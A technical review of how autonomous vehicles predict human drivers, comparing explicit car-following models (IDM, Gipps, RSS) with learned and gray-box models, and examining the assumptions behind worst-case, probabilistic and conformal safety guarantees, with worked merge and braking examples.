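# Predicting human drivers for autonomous vehicles: explicit driver models, learned models, and the guarantees each can give

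## Predicting other drivers: the task and the two kinds of model

An autonomous vehicle cannot know what the people around it will do next, so it has to choose its own movements based on an estimate of theirs. Engineers usually divide this work among several systems. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into the positions of nearby road users, prediction estimates where they will be over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path and a speed for the autonomous vehicle, which is called the ego vehicle. A driver model is anything that takes a traffic situation and predicts what a human driver will do, or how likely each possible action is. It can be a rule, an equation or a neural network. Explicit driver models have a few parameters with clear meanings, while learned models are general-purpose functions fitted to recorded traffic. The two kinds differ in how much real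 behaviour they can reproduce and in what anyone can prove about a vehicle that relies on them.

### A merge

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a highway on-ramp that is about to end. A human driver is approaching slightly behind it in the lane it has to join, and the only usable gap is in front of that driver. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) treats the human driver as choosing whether to yield or to proceed and close the gap. The ego vehicle should go ahead if the driver yields and drop back if the driver proceeds. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) simulates both cases from the same starting positions. Its planner predicts that a normal driver will yield and merges in front, but it lets an aggressive driver pass first.

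If the ego vehicle wrongly predicts that another driver will yield, it pulls out into the path of a moving car. If it fails to predict that the driver will yield, it may reach the end of the ramp before it can merge.

*Interpretable and Realtime Predictions of Social Interactions for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, 2021) describes planners that use predictions to steer through less risky parts of the road and planners that use them to rule some parts out entirely. If the excluded area contains every position the other car could occupy, any path outside it avoids that car. But an area large enough to guarantee this may cover the whole lane and leave the ego vehicle unable to move.

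The human driver's choice also depends on what the ego vehicle does. The simplest designs ignore this and plan around a fixed forecast. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the excessive caution of such vehicles in dense traffic to this approach, because the planner doesn't account for the possibility that another driver might make room. The alternative is to predict the driver's response to each plan under consideration, which makes prediction and planning depend on each other. Mustafa and colleagues handle this by sampling many candidate paths for the ego vehicle, simulating the other drivers' responses to each, and weighting the candidates by their cost.

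A planner of this kind can also err in the opposite direction, becoming too bold if its model always predicts that other drivers will adapt to the ego vehicle. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) explain that the controller uses the driver model to evaluate its own actions, so a poor model leads it to act on false predictions.

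### What goes in and what comes out

The basic input is a short history of positions, seen from above and sampled at a fixed rate. In one of Anderson's examples, the method uses three seconds of history, at ten positions a second, to predict the next five seconds. Many methods also use context. The survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes maps, road geometry, traffic signals and static obstacles in this context. A method that predicts how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle also takes that vehicle's possible plan as input. All of these inputs except the plan and any stored map come through perception, so they contain measurement errors and may omit a car behind a truck.

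*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) separates a driver's physical state from an internal state. The internal state includes intentions, such as whether to let the ego vehicle in, and traits such as style, skill, fatigue and distraction. These are among the things that matter most for prediction, but sensors outside the driver's car cannot measure them directly, so a model has to infer them from motion or leave them out.

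The output takes one of several forms. A single path is the easiest to plan around, but it leaves out the alternatives. It might show the driver in the merge holding a steady speed even though a yield was nearly as likely. Several weighted paths can include both outcomes, such as a yield with probability 0.7 and a refusal with probability 0.3, so the planner can weigh the delay from waiting against the risk of going. The output can also be a region of road, such as the reachable set, which contains every position the car could reach within a given time, without assigning probabilities. Brown and colleagues recommend it for worst-case analysis, including for controllers that must cope with a hostile driver. Its drawback is that it keeps growing as the prediction extends further into the future.

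### Explicit models, learned models and mixtures

In model-based prediction, the designer fixes the structure of the driver model in advance, and each of its few parameters has a meaning. One example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an equation that gives a follower's acceleration from its speed, its gap and its closing speed. To predict the merge, a computer applies such an equation to each car, moves the scene forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. An engineer who doubts the result can check the driver's following gap set in the model and change it. Other explicit models describe a driver's preferences and derive actions from them. In a noisily rational model, for example, the driver picks better actions with exponentially higher probability.

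Data-driven models learn to predict from recordings of drivers. A recurrent neural network, which like the transformer is a neural sequence model, processes a car's past positions in order and outputs the next one. It then uses that output as input to predict the position after that. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to what the recorded drivers did. The network has no built-in rule that drivers keep a following distance, so if it reproduces one, it has learned the pattern from the data. According to Anderson, most interpretable models have fewer than a hundred parameters, while learned models typically have thousands. No single parameter in a learned model represents anything a driver would recognise.

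*Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between black-box and rule-based driver models. Black-box models can capture nuanced behaviour, but they are hard to interpret and sometimes produce unrealistic or even dangerous driving. Rule-based models are interpretable, and a designer can build safe behaviour into them, but their small number of parameters limits the behaviour they can express.

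Their own method combines the two kinds of model. It keeps the IDM equation but estimates the parameters for each driver during the drive. The computer tracks many candidate settings and favours those that best reproduce what the driver has just done. This is a gray-box model, which keeps an explicit structure and learns its parameters, or a correction to it, from data. Siebinga and colleagues examine another gray-box model. Its designers chose in advance what a driver cares about (a preferred speed, the lane, the edge of the road, not hitting anyone), and an algorithm learns from recordings how much weight to give each concern. The boundary between explicit and gray-box models is loose, since engineers calibrate most explicit models on some data. The explicit structure determines which behaviours a model cannot produce, however good the data are.

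### Three senses of "guarantee"

Papers on safe driving use the word "guarantee" for quite different claims. The clearest difference is in what each claim assumes about the human driver.

The strictest guarantee is a worst-case proof that no collision can happen as long as everybody stays within stated limits. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks the driving decisions of a large language model, has a guarantee of this type. It covers all behaviour of other road users that is consistent with the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions. No proof is available without such limits. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car surrounded by others, where the car can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it. Planning for the extreme worst case would make driving impossible, so they base their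 Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules on worst cases they consider reasonable. The rules derive safe distances from stated bounds on how other drivers brake and accelerate. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, also states that future safety cannot be assured without assumptions about other vehicles.

Such a proof applies to the merge only if this driver stays within the bounds on this occasion, regardless of how often drivers in general do. This is a strength when the bounds are wide and the driver is merely unusual, because the proof still holds. Once a driver exceeds the bounds, the proof guarantees nothing.

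A probability bound allows exceptions but limits how often they occur. The designer sets a safety threshold (δ), the allowed probability that the guarantee fails over a stated time, and the planner accepts only paths whose predicted collision risk stays below δ. The stated time matters because a threshold of one in a thousand for every ten seconds of driving permits a violation about every three hours (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021, *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*).

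The bound allows for rare actions by the human driver, provided they are as rare as the model predicts. The model's probabilities must therefore be right, especially for uncommon actions, because those lead to crashes. A bell-shaped distribution might describe a car's ordinary wandering within its lane very well and still misjudge how often the car swerves out of it. The bound would then rest on a false assumption, even if it was calculated correctly.

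Conformal prediction drops the assumption about the shape of the distribution. It works with any predictor, including an uninterpretable neural network, and uses the predictor's past errors to size a region that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) build a planner on it in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They run the predictor on recorded trajectories that it did not train on and measure the error each time. Then they take the size that, for example, 95 percent of these errors do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of recordings. A circle of that radius around the next prediction contains the true position with at least 95 percent probability, and the planner chooses a path that stays outside the circle.

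The human driver may now behave in any way, but must come from the same population, and be in the same sort of situations, as the drivers in the recordings. Formally, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. To guarantee that the plan is safe, Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the ego vehicle's actions do not change how others behave. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively near pedestrians. The assumption fits a merge poorly, because the ego vehicle depends on the human driver slowing down in response to it.

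The 95 percent coverage is an average over all cases and may not hold for each driver. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) calls this coverage marginal and adds that a conformal region need not be close to the full reachable set. If fewer than one driver in twenty is inattentive, a 95 percent region could miss all of them and still have 95 percent coverage.

### A driver who never saw the ego vehicle

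A driver model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the real behaviour. Suppose the driver in the merge is looking at a phone and does not notice the ego vehicle move in ahead. The driver keeps following the car they last saw in front, at a normal distance from it. A car-following model instead predicts that the driver will brake to restore the gap to the ego vehicle. Its parameters can describe a timid driver who brakes early or an aggressive one who brakes late, but every plausible setting describes someone who responds to the ego vehicle. No single setting makes the modelled driver follow the first car normally while ignoring the ego vehicle.

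Noise is a smaller problem. An attentive driver brakes a little earlier on some days than on others, and a model that is right on average can account for this by widening the spread around its prediction. When there is too little data, a correct parameter setting exists but two seconds of observation are not enough to find it, and a few more seconds will help. More observation does not help with the driver on the phone, because no setting of the car-following parameters fits that driver. If the other car holds its speed as the ego vehicle edges over, an estimator restricted to those parameters will settle on aggressive values, more firmly with each observation. It will then predict that the driver will brake late and hard, when in fact the driver does not brake.

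Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that if a model assumes the wrong shape for the probability distribution of drivers' behaviour, recording more traffic can reduce the model's error but not eliminate it.

A driver model that leaves out attention can be extended with a parameter for it. Brown and colleagues found a few models with such parameters, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes cognitive models that simulate inattentive or distracted drivers, mainly for testing autonomous vehicles. These models can represent a driver who is on the phone, but the ego vehicle still has to infer that the driver is distracted, and Anderson notes that it can rarely observe gaze. Adding the parameter is an improvement because it removes the misspecification, but the vehicle may not get enough data to estimate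 it in the two or three seconds that a merge allows.

A neural network has far more freedom and could in principle learn that some drivers do not react. But a network whose only input is past positions cannot distinguish a driver who has seen the ego vehicle from one who has not if their past positions are identical, so it can at best give weight to both outcomes. Its output may also have a fixed form. Cheng and colleagues observe that most neural motion predictors express their uncertainty as a Gaussian (a bell curve), which is as much a structural assumption as anything in an explicit model.

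A worst-case region may work better for the inattentive driver than either kind of model, depending on its assumptions. The region includes this driver's motion if it is based only on how fast a car can physically speed up and slow down, but not if it is also based on the assumption that every driver keeps a legal distance from the car ahead.

### Traffic unlike the recordings

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or calibrated on and those in which it is used. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the causes. A network trained only on free-flowing highway traffic may do badly in a queue, where drivers leave gaps that would be alarmingly short at speed. This problem differs from misspecification because the network can still describe the traffic it was fitted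 to accurately. Distribution shift also affects explicit models. A following gap calibrated in one country may be wrong in another, but the engineer can at least see which number to change.

Shift is a particular problem for conformal prediction because the size of the region comes from past errors. If the new traffic is harder to predict, those errors understate the new ones, and the region may be too small. Rahaman and colleagues use larger regions that remain valid up to a stated amount of shift. The guarantee then again depends on an assumption about the world, namely that the actual shift doesn't exceed that amount.

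The ego vehicle can also cause distribution shift. Recordings show people responding to other human drivers. If an autonomous vehicle merges more hesitantly than a person would, the drivers behind it may behave in ways that the recordings seldom contain. As such vehicles become more common, the old recordings become less representative of current traffic.

### Testing on recordings and in simulation

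Open-loop testing compares predictions with a fixed recording. The tester gives the predictor the first seconds of a real merge and measures how far the predicted path is from the one the driver took. The test takes little effort and is repeatable, but an average distance can hide a serious error. Siebinga and colleagues give the example of a predicted path that has a small distance error because it runs only slightly to one side of the real one, but that passes through a car in the next lane.

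In an open-loop test nothing follows from a mistake, either. On the road, the ego vehicle acts on a slightly wrong prediction, arrives at a slightly different place, and has to predict again from there. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that scoring against a logged future cannot reveal how such errors compound. Closed-loop testing can, because the vehicle acts on its predictions and a simulator works out what happens next. (Brown and colleagues use the same two terms for how a model computes its predictions, which is a separate matter.)

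A closed-loop test needs some way to move the other cars. One option is to replay their recorded motion while only the ego vehicle moves freely. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but evaluates with replay, so that flaws in the simulated drivers do not distort the score. However, a replayed driver cannot yield. If the ego vehicle merges a second earlier than the car in the recording did, the driver behind still moves exactly as recorded.

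The other option is traffic that reacts, which requires a driver model. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the IDM controls a simulated car that makes room for the ego vehicle to merge. Siebinga and colleagues object that researchers often have not checked these models against natural driving. They list some studies that use the IDM to predict drivers and others that use it to simulate them. If one study does both, the simulated drivers behave exactly as the predictor assumes, so the test cannot reveal where the model differs from human drivers. Some researchers use human participants instead, but often with a top-down display much like a video game, where the participants feel no motion and face no risk.

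## What car-following models prove, and on which assumptions

A car-following model calculates one driver's speed or acceleration from the motion of the car ahead. The IDM and the older Gipps model describe what a following driver does. RSS uses similar mechanics to calculate how far back a vehicle must stay so that it can always stop in time. All three are simple enough to check by hand, so readers can easily see where each proof depends on an assumption about another driver.

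### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented the IDM as a way to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. Besides predicting and simulating drivers with it, engineers sometimes use it to drive the ego vehicle itself. The follower's acceleration is

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s∗/s)²]

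where v is the follower's speed and s is the gap from bumper to bumper. The quantity s∗ is the gap that the driver wants at that moment:

s∗ = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here Δv is the closing speed, meaning the follower's speed minus the leader's. The other symbols are parameters that describe the driver:

- v₀ is the desired speed, which the driver would hold on an empty road.
- T is the time gap, or how many seconds behind the leader the driver likes to stay.
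- s₀ is the gap the driver leaves when traffic is at a standstill.
- a is the maximum acceleration.
- b is the braking rate that the driver finds comfortable.

The exponent 4 controls how late the acceleration tapers off as the car approaches its desired speed, and modellers usually keep it at 4. The textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* gives typical highway values of 120 km/h for v₀, 1 second for T, 2 metres for s₀, 1 m/s² for a and 1.5 m/s² for b. For city traffic it changes only the desired speed, to 54 km/h, on the assumption that people who drive aggressively on a highway also do so in town.

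On an empty road s is very large, the last term of the first equation vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. Behind another car, the last term grows as the gap shrinks, and the car slows down. If both cars travel at the same constant speed, the acceleration and Δv are zero and the equation reduces to a formula for the steady gap:

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

For a driver at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a desired speed of 33.3 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres, the fraction's numerator is 32 metres and its denominator is 0.93, so the driver follows at a gap of about 34 metres.

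The same formula turns a statement about a driver into one about positions. "This driver keeps between 1 and 2 seconds" means T lies between 1 and 2, which puts the steady gap at 20 m/s between about 24 and 45 metres. Because the gap increases with T, an engineer only has to calculate it at the two ends of the range. Someone who doubts the range can compare it with recorded traffic or with what driving instructors teach. However, the calculated gaps apply only to a driver who behaves as the equation describes.

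The term with Δv controls how the modelled driver approaches something slower. A car at speed v that is s metres from a stationary obstacle must brake at v²/(2s) or more to stop in time. If we ignore the smaller terms, the IDM brakes at the square of this required rate divided by b, the comfortable deceleration. Suppose b is 1.5 m/s² and the car is doing 20 m/s. With the obstacle 100 metres away, the required rate is 2 m/s² and the model brakes at about 2.7, so the required rate falls. At 200 metres, the required rate is 1 m/s² and the model brakes at only about 0.7, so the required rate rises. In both cases the required rate moves towards b. Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free because of this behaviour.

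That result is about simulated cars, and it assumes a driver who reacts instantly and brakes that can deliver whatever deceleration the equation requires. At the same speed, but with the obstacle only 20 metres away, the formula gives a deceleration of about 67 m/s², nearly seven times the acceleration of gravity, which no road car can achieve. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* points out that the IDM has no reaction time and is therefore closer to adaptive cruise control than to a human driver. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) starts from principles for safe and human-like following, including limits on comfortable acceleration and braking, and identifies limitations in both the IDM and Gipps's model.

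### A follower who looks away

Suppose the two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 34 metres apart, when the leader brakes at 6 m/s². At the same moment, the follower looks down at a phone for two seconds and holds a steady speed. By the time the follower looks up, the gap has shrunk to 22 metres and the leader has slowed to 8 m/s.

With the textbook's values for a and b, the IDM instead predicts that the follower starts braking straight away and is braking at more than 4 m/s² by the end of the two seconds. The modelled follower is then travelling at about 14.5 m/s with a gap of about 26 metres, and braking at a little over 3 m/s² would be enough to stop behind the leader. The real driver is still travelling at 20 m/s and would have to start braking immediately at more than 7 m/s². The predicted position is wrong by only about 4 metres, but the model predicts ordinary firm braking when the real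 driver is close to a crash.

This is another case of misspecification, so adjusting the parameters doesn't solve it. If an engineer made the modelled driver so insensitive that it hardly braked during the two seconds, it would not brake hard afterwards either.

The textbook chapter mentions extensions of the IDM that add a reaction time and errors of judgement. A long reaction time reasonably describes a sleepy driver, who reacts late every time, but not a driver who pays attention for ten minutes and then sees nothing for two seconds.

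### Gipps's safe speed

*A behavioural car-following model for computer simulation* (Gipps, 1981) assumes that each driver sets limits on how hard they will brake and accelerate. In the model, the driver chooses a speed from which they can still stop if the leader suddenly brakes to a halt. The textbook chapter derives a simplified version as follows.

Let the leader be travelling at speed u and brake at a constant rate b. It stops after u²/(2b) metres. The follower, at speed v, takes a reaction time Δt to respond and covers vΔt metres in the meantime. It then brakes at the same rate b and needs another v²/(2b) metres. If it is to stop at least s₀ behind the leader, the gap at the start has to satisfy

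s ≥ s₀ + vΔt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2b)

The highest v that satisfies this condition is the safe speed:

safe speed = −bΔt + √(b²Δt² + u² + 2b(s − s₀))

At each step of the simulation, the modelled driver takes the lowest of the safe speed, the desired speed, and the speed it can reach by accelerating at its normal rate.

The weak point is the assumption that both cars brake at the same rate, b. When they travel at equal speeds, their braking distances cancel, and the required gap is s₀ + vΔt, whatever the value of b. With the chapter's highway values of a 1.1-second reaction time and a 3-metre minimum gap, that is 30.5 metres at 25 m/s. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², the leader stops within 39 metres, so the follower has about 70 metres in which to stop but needs 106.

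Setting b to the hardest possible braking would prevent all collisions between the modelled cars, but they would brake fully every time they slowed down. If b is a comfortable rate, according to the chapter, the model can produce accidents when a leader brakes harder than that.

### The RSS following distance

RSS avoids this problem by using a different braking rate for each car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* builds RSS from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, not something to take, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The following distance is the mathematical form of the first rule.

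The ego vehicle travels at speed v behind a leader travelling at speed u in the same lane. The calculation has four parameters:

- ρ is the longest time the ego vehicle takes to respond.
- a is the most it can accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the hardest the leader will brake.

In the worst case the leader starts braking at B now and continues until it stops, which takes u²/(2B) metres. The ego vehicle has not responded yet and happens to be accelerating as hard as it can. During the response time it covers vρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b and travels another (v + aρ)²/(2b) metres before stopping. To stop behind the leader, it therefore needs a gap of at least

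d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative.

The argument so far shows only that the two cars don't touch once both have stopped, and they might still touch before then. The proof rules this out by requiring b to be smaller than B, so that the leader loses speed faster than the ego vehicle does. If the two speeds are ever equal, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. If the leader was faster before that moment, the gap was growing. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end, and it is positive at both.

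RSS extends this from one braking manoeuvre to a whole drive by prescribing a "proper response". When the gap becomes smaller than d, the ego vehicle may do anything during the response time except accelerate by more than a. After that it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. Every unsafe period begins at the safe distance, where the calculation above shows that the proper response prevents a collision. Applying this argument to each unsafe period in turn covers the whole drive.

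The result is a theorem that the ego vehicle will never hit the car in front, provided that car never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards, and the ego vehicle responds within ρ and has brakes that achieve b. The theorem does not rule out the car behind hitting the ego vehicle. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* extends the rules to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and argues that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to them. However, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined over 14 million data points from recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo and found that just over half of drivers kept strictly to a safety-distance rule. Most of the others broke it only slightly.

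### A valid proof with a false premise

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The ego vehicle has a response time of 1 second, during which it accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the ego vehicle covers 26 metres and reaches 27 m/s before it starts to brake, then takes another 91 metres to stop. The leader stops after 39 metres. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, about 78 metres.

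Suppose that the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s². It stops after 33 metres, about 6 metres sooner than the calculation allowed for. An ego vehicle that starts at exactly the safe distance and brakes at exactly 4 m/s² then hits the stationary leader at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The proof is valid, but its assumption about how hard the leader can brake is false. Neither rechecking the algebra nor testing whether the ego vehicle followed the rule would have revealed this.

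A real vehicle would have some margin here, because 4 m/s² is the minimum braking required of it. Braking at 4.3 m/s² would have avoided this crash, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the margin will be enough, because it covers only leaders that stay within the bound.

The requirement that b be smaller than B also matters in practice. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the distance formula can miss collisions when the ego vehicle has the better brakes. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at no more than 4, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a negative value, so the required distance is zero. But the ego vehicle is still accelerating during the response time while the leader is already slowing down, and it gets 7.5 metres closer before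 its speed drops to the leader's. If the initial gap is smaller than that, it hits the leader, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for this case. The original theorem is still correct, because it excludes the case, but an engineer who applied the formula to a car with good brakes behind a heavy truck could get a distance that is too short.

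### Bounding behaviour without predicting it

In the merge from the previous section, the IDM would predict, rightly or wrongly, whether the driver behind will yield. RSS only limits what that driver might do, so it cannot make that prediction. Within those limits, it treats hard braking, gentle braking and no braking as equally possible. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes RSS as treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it.

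A vehicle can therefore use RSS with any kind of prediction. The same work uses a simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The main one drives as long as the RSS distance holds. If the distance becomes too short, a much simpler controller takes over, carries out the proper response, and hands back control once there is a comfortable margin. The main controller could rely on a neural network about which nobody can prove anything, because the safety proof covers only the switch and the simple controller. But *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* acknowledges that proper responses can be harsh, so a vehicle whose poor predictions often bring it too close would often brake hard.

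### Reachable sets and the cost of caution

The RSS distance applies only to a car following another in a lane. Reachable sets extend the same worst-case reasoning to any situation, given bounds on the other car's speed, acceleration and steering.

The bounds determine how fast such a set grows. If a car travelling at 25 m/s can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², its possible positions along the lane cover 5 metres after one second, 20 metres after two and 45 metres after three. The length increases with the square of the time. If the car can also change lanes, the set soon fills the road.

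Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 22 m/s, 30 metres in front of a driver travelling at 25 m/s, and holds its speed. If the bounds allow the driver to accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout, the driver's reachable set extends to the ego vehicle's rear bumper after about 4.2 seconds. A planner that plans five seconds ahead and avoids the entire set would reject the merge. Yet the driver could avoid a collision by slowing at 0.15 m/s², which requires only easing off the accelerator.

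Engineers can shrink the set by also assuming that the driver behind will respond within a given time and then brake at a given rate or harder. The proof then depends on that driver noticing the ego vehicle, and the resulting distances are still long. If everyone is travelling at 25 m/s and the ego vehicle applies the 78 metres from the example to both new neighbours, it needs a gap of more than 160 metres. Drivers who behave like the IDM with a time gap of 1.5 seconds leave about 48 metres at that speed, so the ego vehicle would wait on the ramp until traffic thinned out.

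The developers of RSS were aware of this problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* rejects the interpretation of careful driving in which a car changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. If the model set no limit on the leader's braking, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in the paper's example means following at 117 metres.

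Weather makes the range of distances much wider. Koopman and colleagues calculate the distance needed between two cars at 25 m/s under different road and brake conditions, with a response time of half a second. It is 1.4 metres when the ego vehicle has excellent grip and the leader can barely brake, and 727 metres when the ego vehicle is on ice and the leader is on a good surface. A single bound that was safe in all conditions would require 727 metres even on a dry summer day, which they argue other road users would be unlikely to tolerate.

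They suggest dividing the vehicle's operating conditions into many small segments, each with its own bounds and its own proof. One segment might be a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a steep road with ice. The vehicle switches between segments using weather reports, maps and its own measurements, so it might select an icy segment before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it has detected no ice. This allows shorter following distances in good conditions. The remaining uncertainty is in the choice of segment. If the vehicle selects a dry segment when there is ice, the proof for that segment does not apply.

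### Choosing the bounds

A proof of this kind is only as useful as the numbers it assumes, and people disagree about what they should be. Koopman and colleagues raise several objections, even though Intel, which owned the company that developed RSS, supported their study and employed one of them. They argue that no single value for the lead car's maximum braking is true of every car. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but better tyres, upgraded brakes or a driver with a stronger leg can make a car brake harder, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

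The ego vehicle's braking is uncertain too. Its brakes may be hot or wet and its tyres worn, and in snow it may brake on ice while the leader, slightly to one side, brakes on a cleared strip. Picking a value that is almost always right and calling it the worst case "simply buries the problem", in their view, because a probability is still there but no longer visible.

Published values vary a good deal. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* reports an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which analyses recordings of German highways, uses 0.6 seconds and stronger braking by the ego vehicle. It sets that braking value so that the result roughly matches the German rule of thumb of following at a distance in metres of half the speed in km/h. The table shows what these values imply when both cars are travelling at 25 m/s.

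| Values used | Response time (s) | Ego acceleration (m/s²) | Ego braking (m/s²) | Leader's maximum braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 42 |
| *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
| Worked example | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 78 |
| Worked example, harder-braking leader | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 86 |
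| Worked example, no limit on the leader | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | none | 117 |

Every row comes from the same theorem. A vehicle could keep a gap of either 42 or 86 metres and have a valid proof that it will not hit the car in front.

Another option is to estimate the values from traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a learned motion-forecasting method, infers RSS parameters such as maximum acceleration and braking limits from surrounding vehicles' past movements, because the parameters vary with the weather, the vehicle and the driver's style. This should make the values more realistic on average. But if a driver hasn't braked hard in the last few seconds, their movements don't show how hard they can brake. The proof depends on that limit, and an estimate of it can be wrong like any other prediction.

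The engineering association IEEE (2022) issued standard 2846 in April of that year. It lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety-related models for automated driving. The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's working group defined in an overview a few months earlier as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

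The overview lists the quantities that need a bound in each of several common situations. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for that car. When there is also a car behind, the developer must assume that car's maximum acceleration, maximum response time and minimum braking rate. For intersections, the overview includes road users who ignore a signal or give up their right of way.

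The overview expresses these bounds as symbols, without values. The working group's review of 30 technical documents shows why agreeing on values would be hard. One source reports a maximum speed of 4.6 m/s for a pedestrian who crosses illegally at an intersection, and others report 12.4 m/s for one who is running. IEEE (2024) later published recommended practice 3321, which gives approaches for identifying and validating values in a given situation. The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

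The overview found only two numerical precedents in regulation at the time. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping classify any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules for autonomous vehicles allow developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure, the safe distance in the worked example would have been 86 metres, enough for the ego vehicle to stop behind the leader that braked at 9.5 m/s².

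Defenders of RSS accept that the parameters are a choice and regard this as an advantage. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as assumptions about the reasonable worst case that set the balance between safety and usefulness, and that a society can adjust to its own expectations. The original RSS paper also proposes that regulators set them. This is a good answer to the complaint that engineers pick the numbers arbitrarily. The parameters can be debated in a way that a neural network's weights cannot, because a legislator can ask why a vehicle assumes 8 m/s² rather than 10 and see that using 10 would add 8 metres to the following distance.

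Public debate is a weaker answer to the objection that some drivers will exceed any practical bound. It can settle which risks a vehicle has to be prepared for and who is at fault when someone goes beyond them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* states that a vehicle that follows the rules is not responsible for an accident, and that accidents will still happen because human drivers may not follow them. Finding out how often that happens requires measuring how people actually drive.

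## Game-theoretic models of drivers and their uncertainty

Car-following models such as the IDM describe how a driver behaves once it is settled which car is ahead, but they leave out how two drivers settle this in a merge. If the ego vehicle counts as the leader as soon as it appears on the ramp, the IDM predicts that the human driver will always make room. If it counts as the leader only once it is in the lane, the IDM predicts that the driver will never make room beforehand.

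Game theory applies to driving when each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. Brown and colleagues use it as the framework for their whole survey. In their description, each driver sees only part of the scene and chooses an action based on his or her internal state. Everyone's actions together produce the next scene.

The worst-case analysis behind reachable sets can also be written as a game in which the human driver does everything physically possible to cause a collision. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, argue that safety systems based on this game keep the ego vehicle safe but intervene so often that it makes little progress. They instead use a game in which each driver has their own goals and neither wants to crash.

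### One payoff table, several predictions

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one of the drivers. The table gives invented payoffs for the merge, with the ego vehicle's first and the human driver's second.

| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle merges | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

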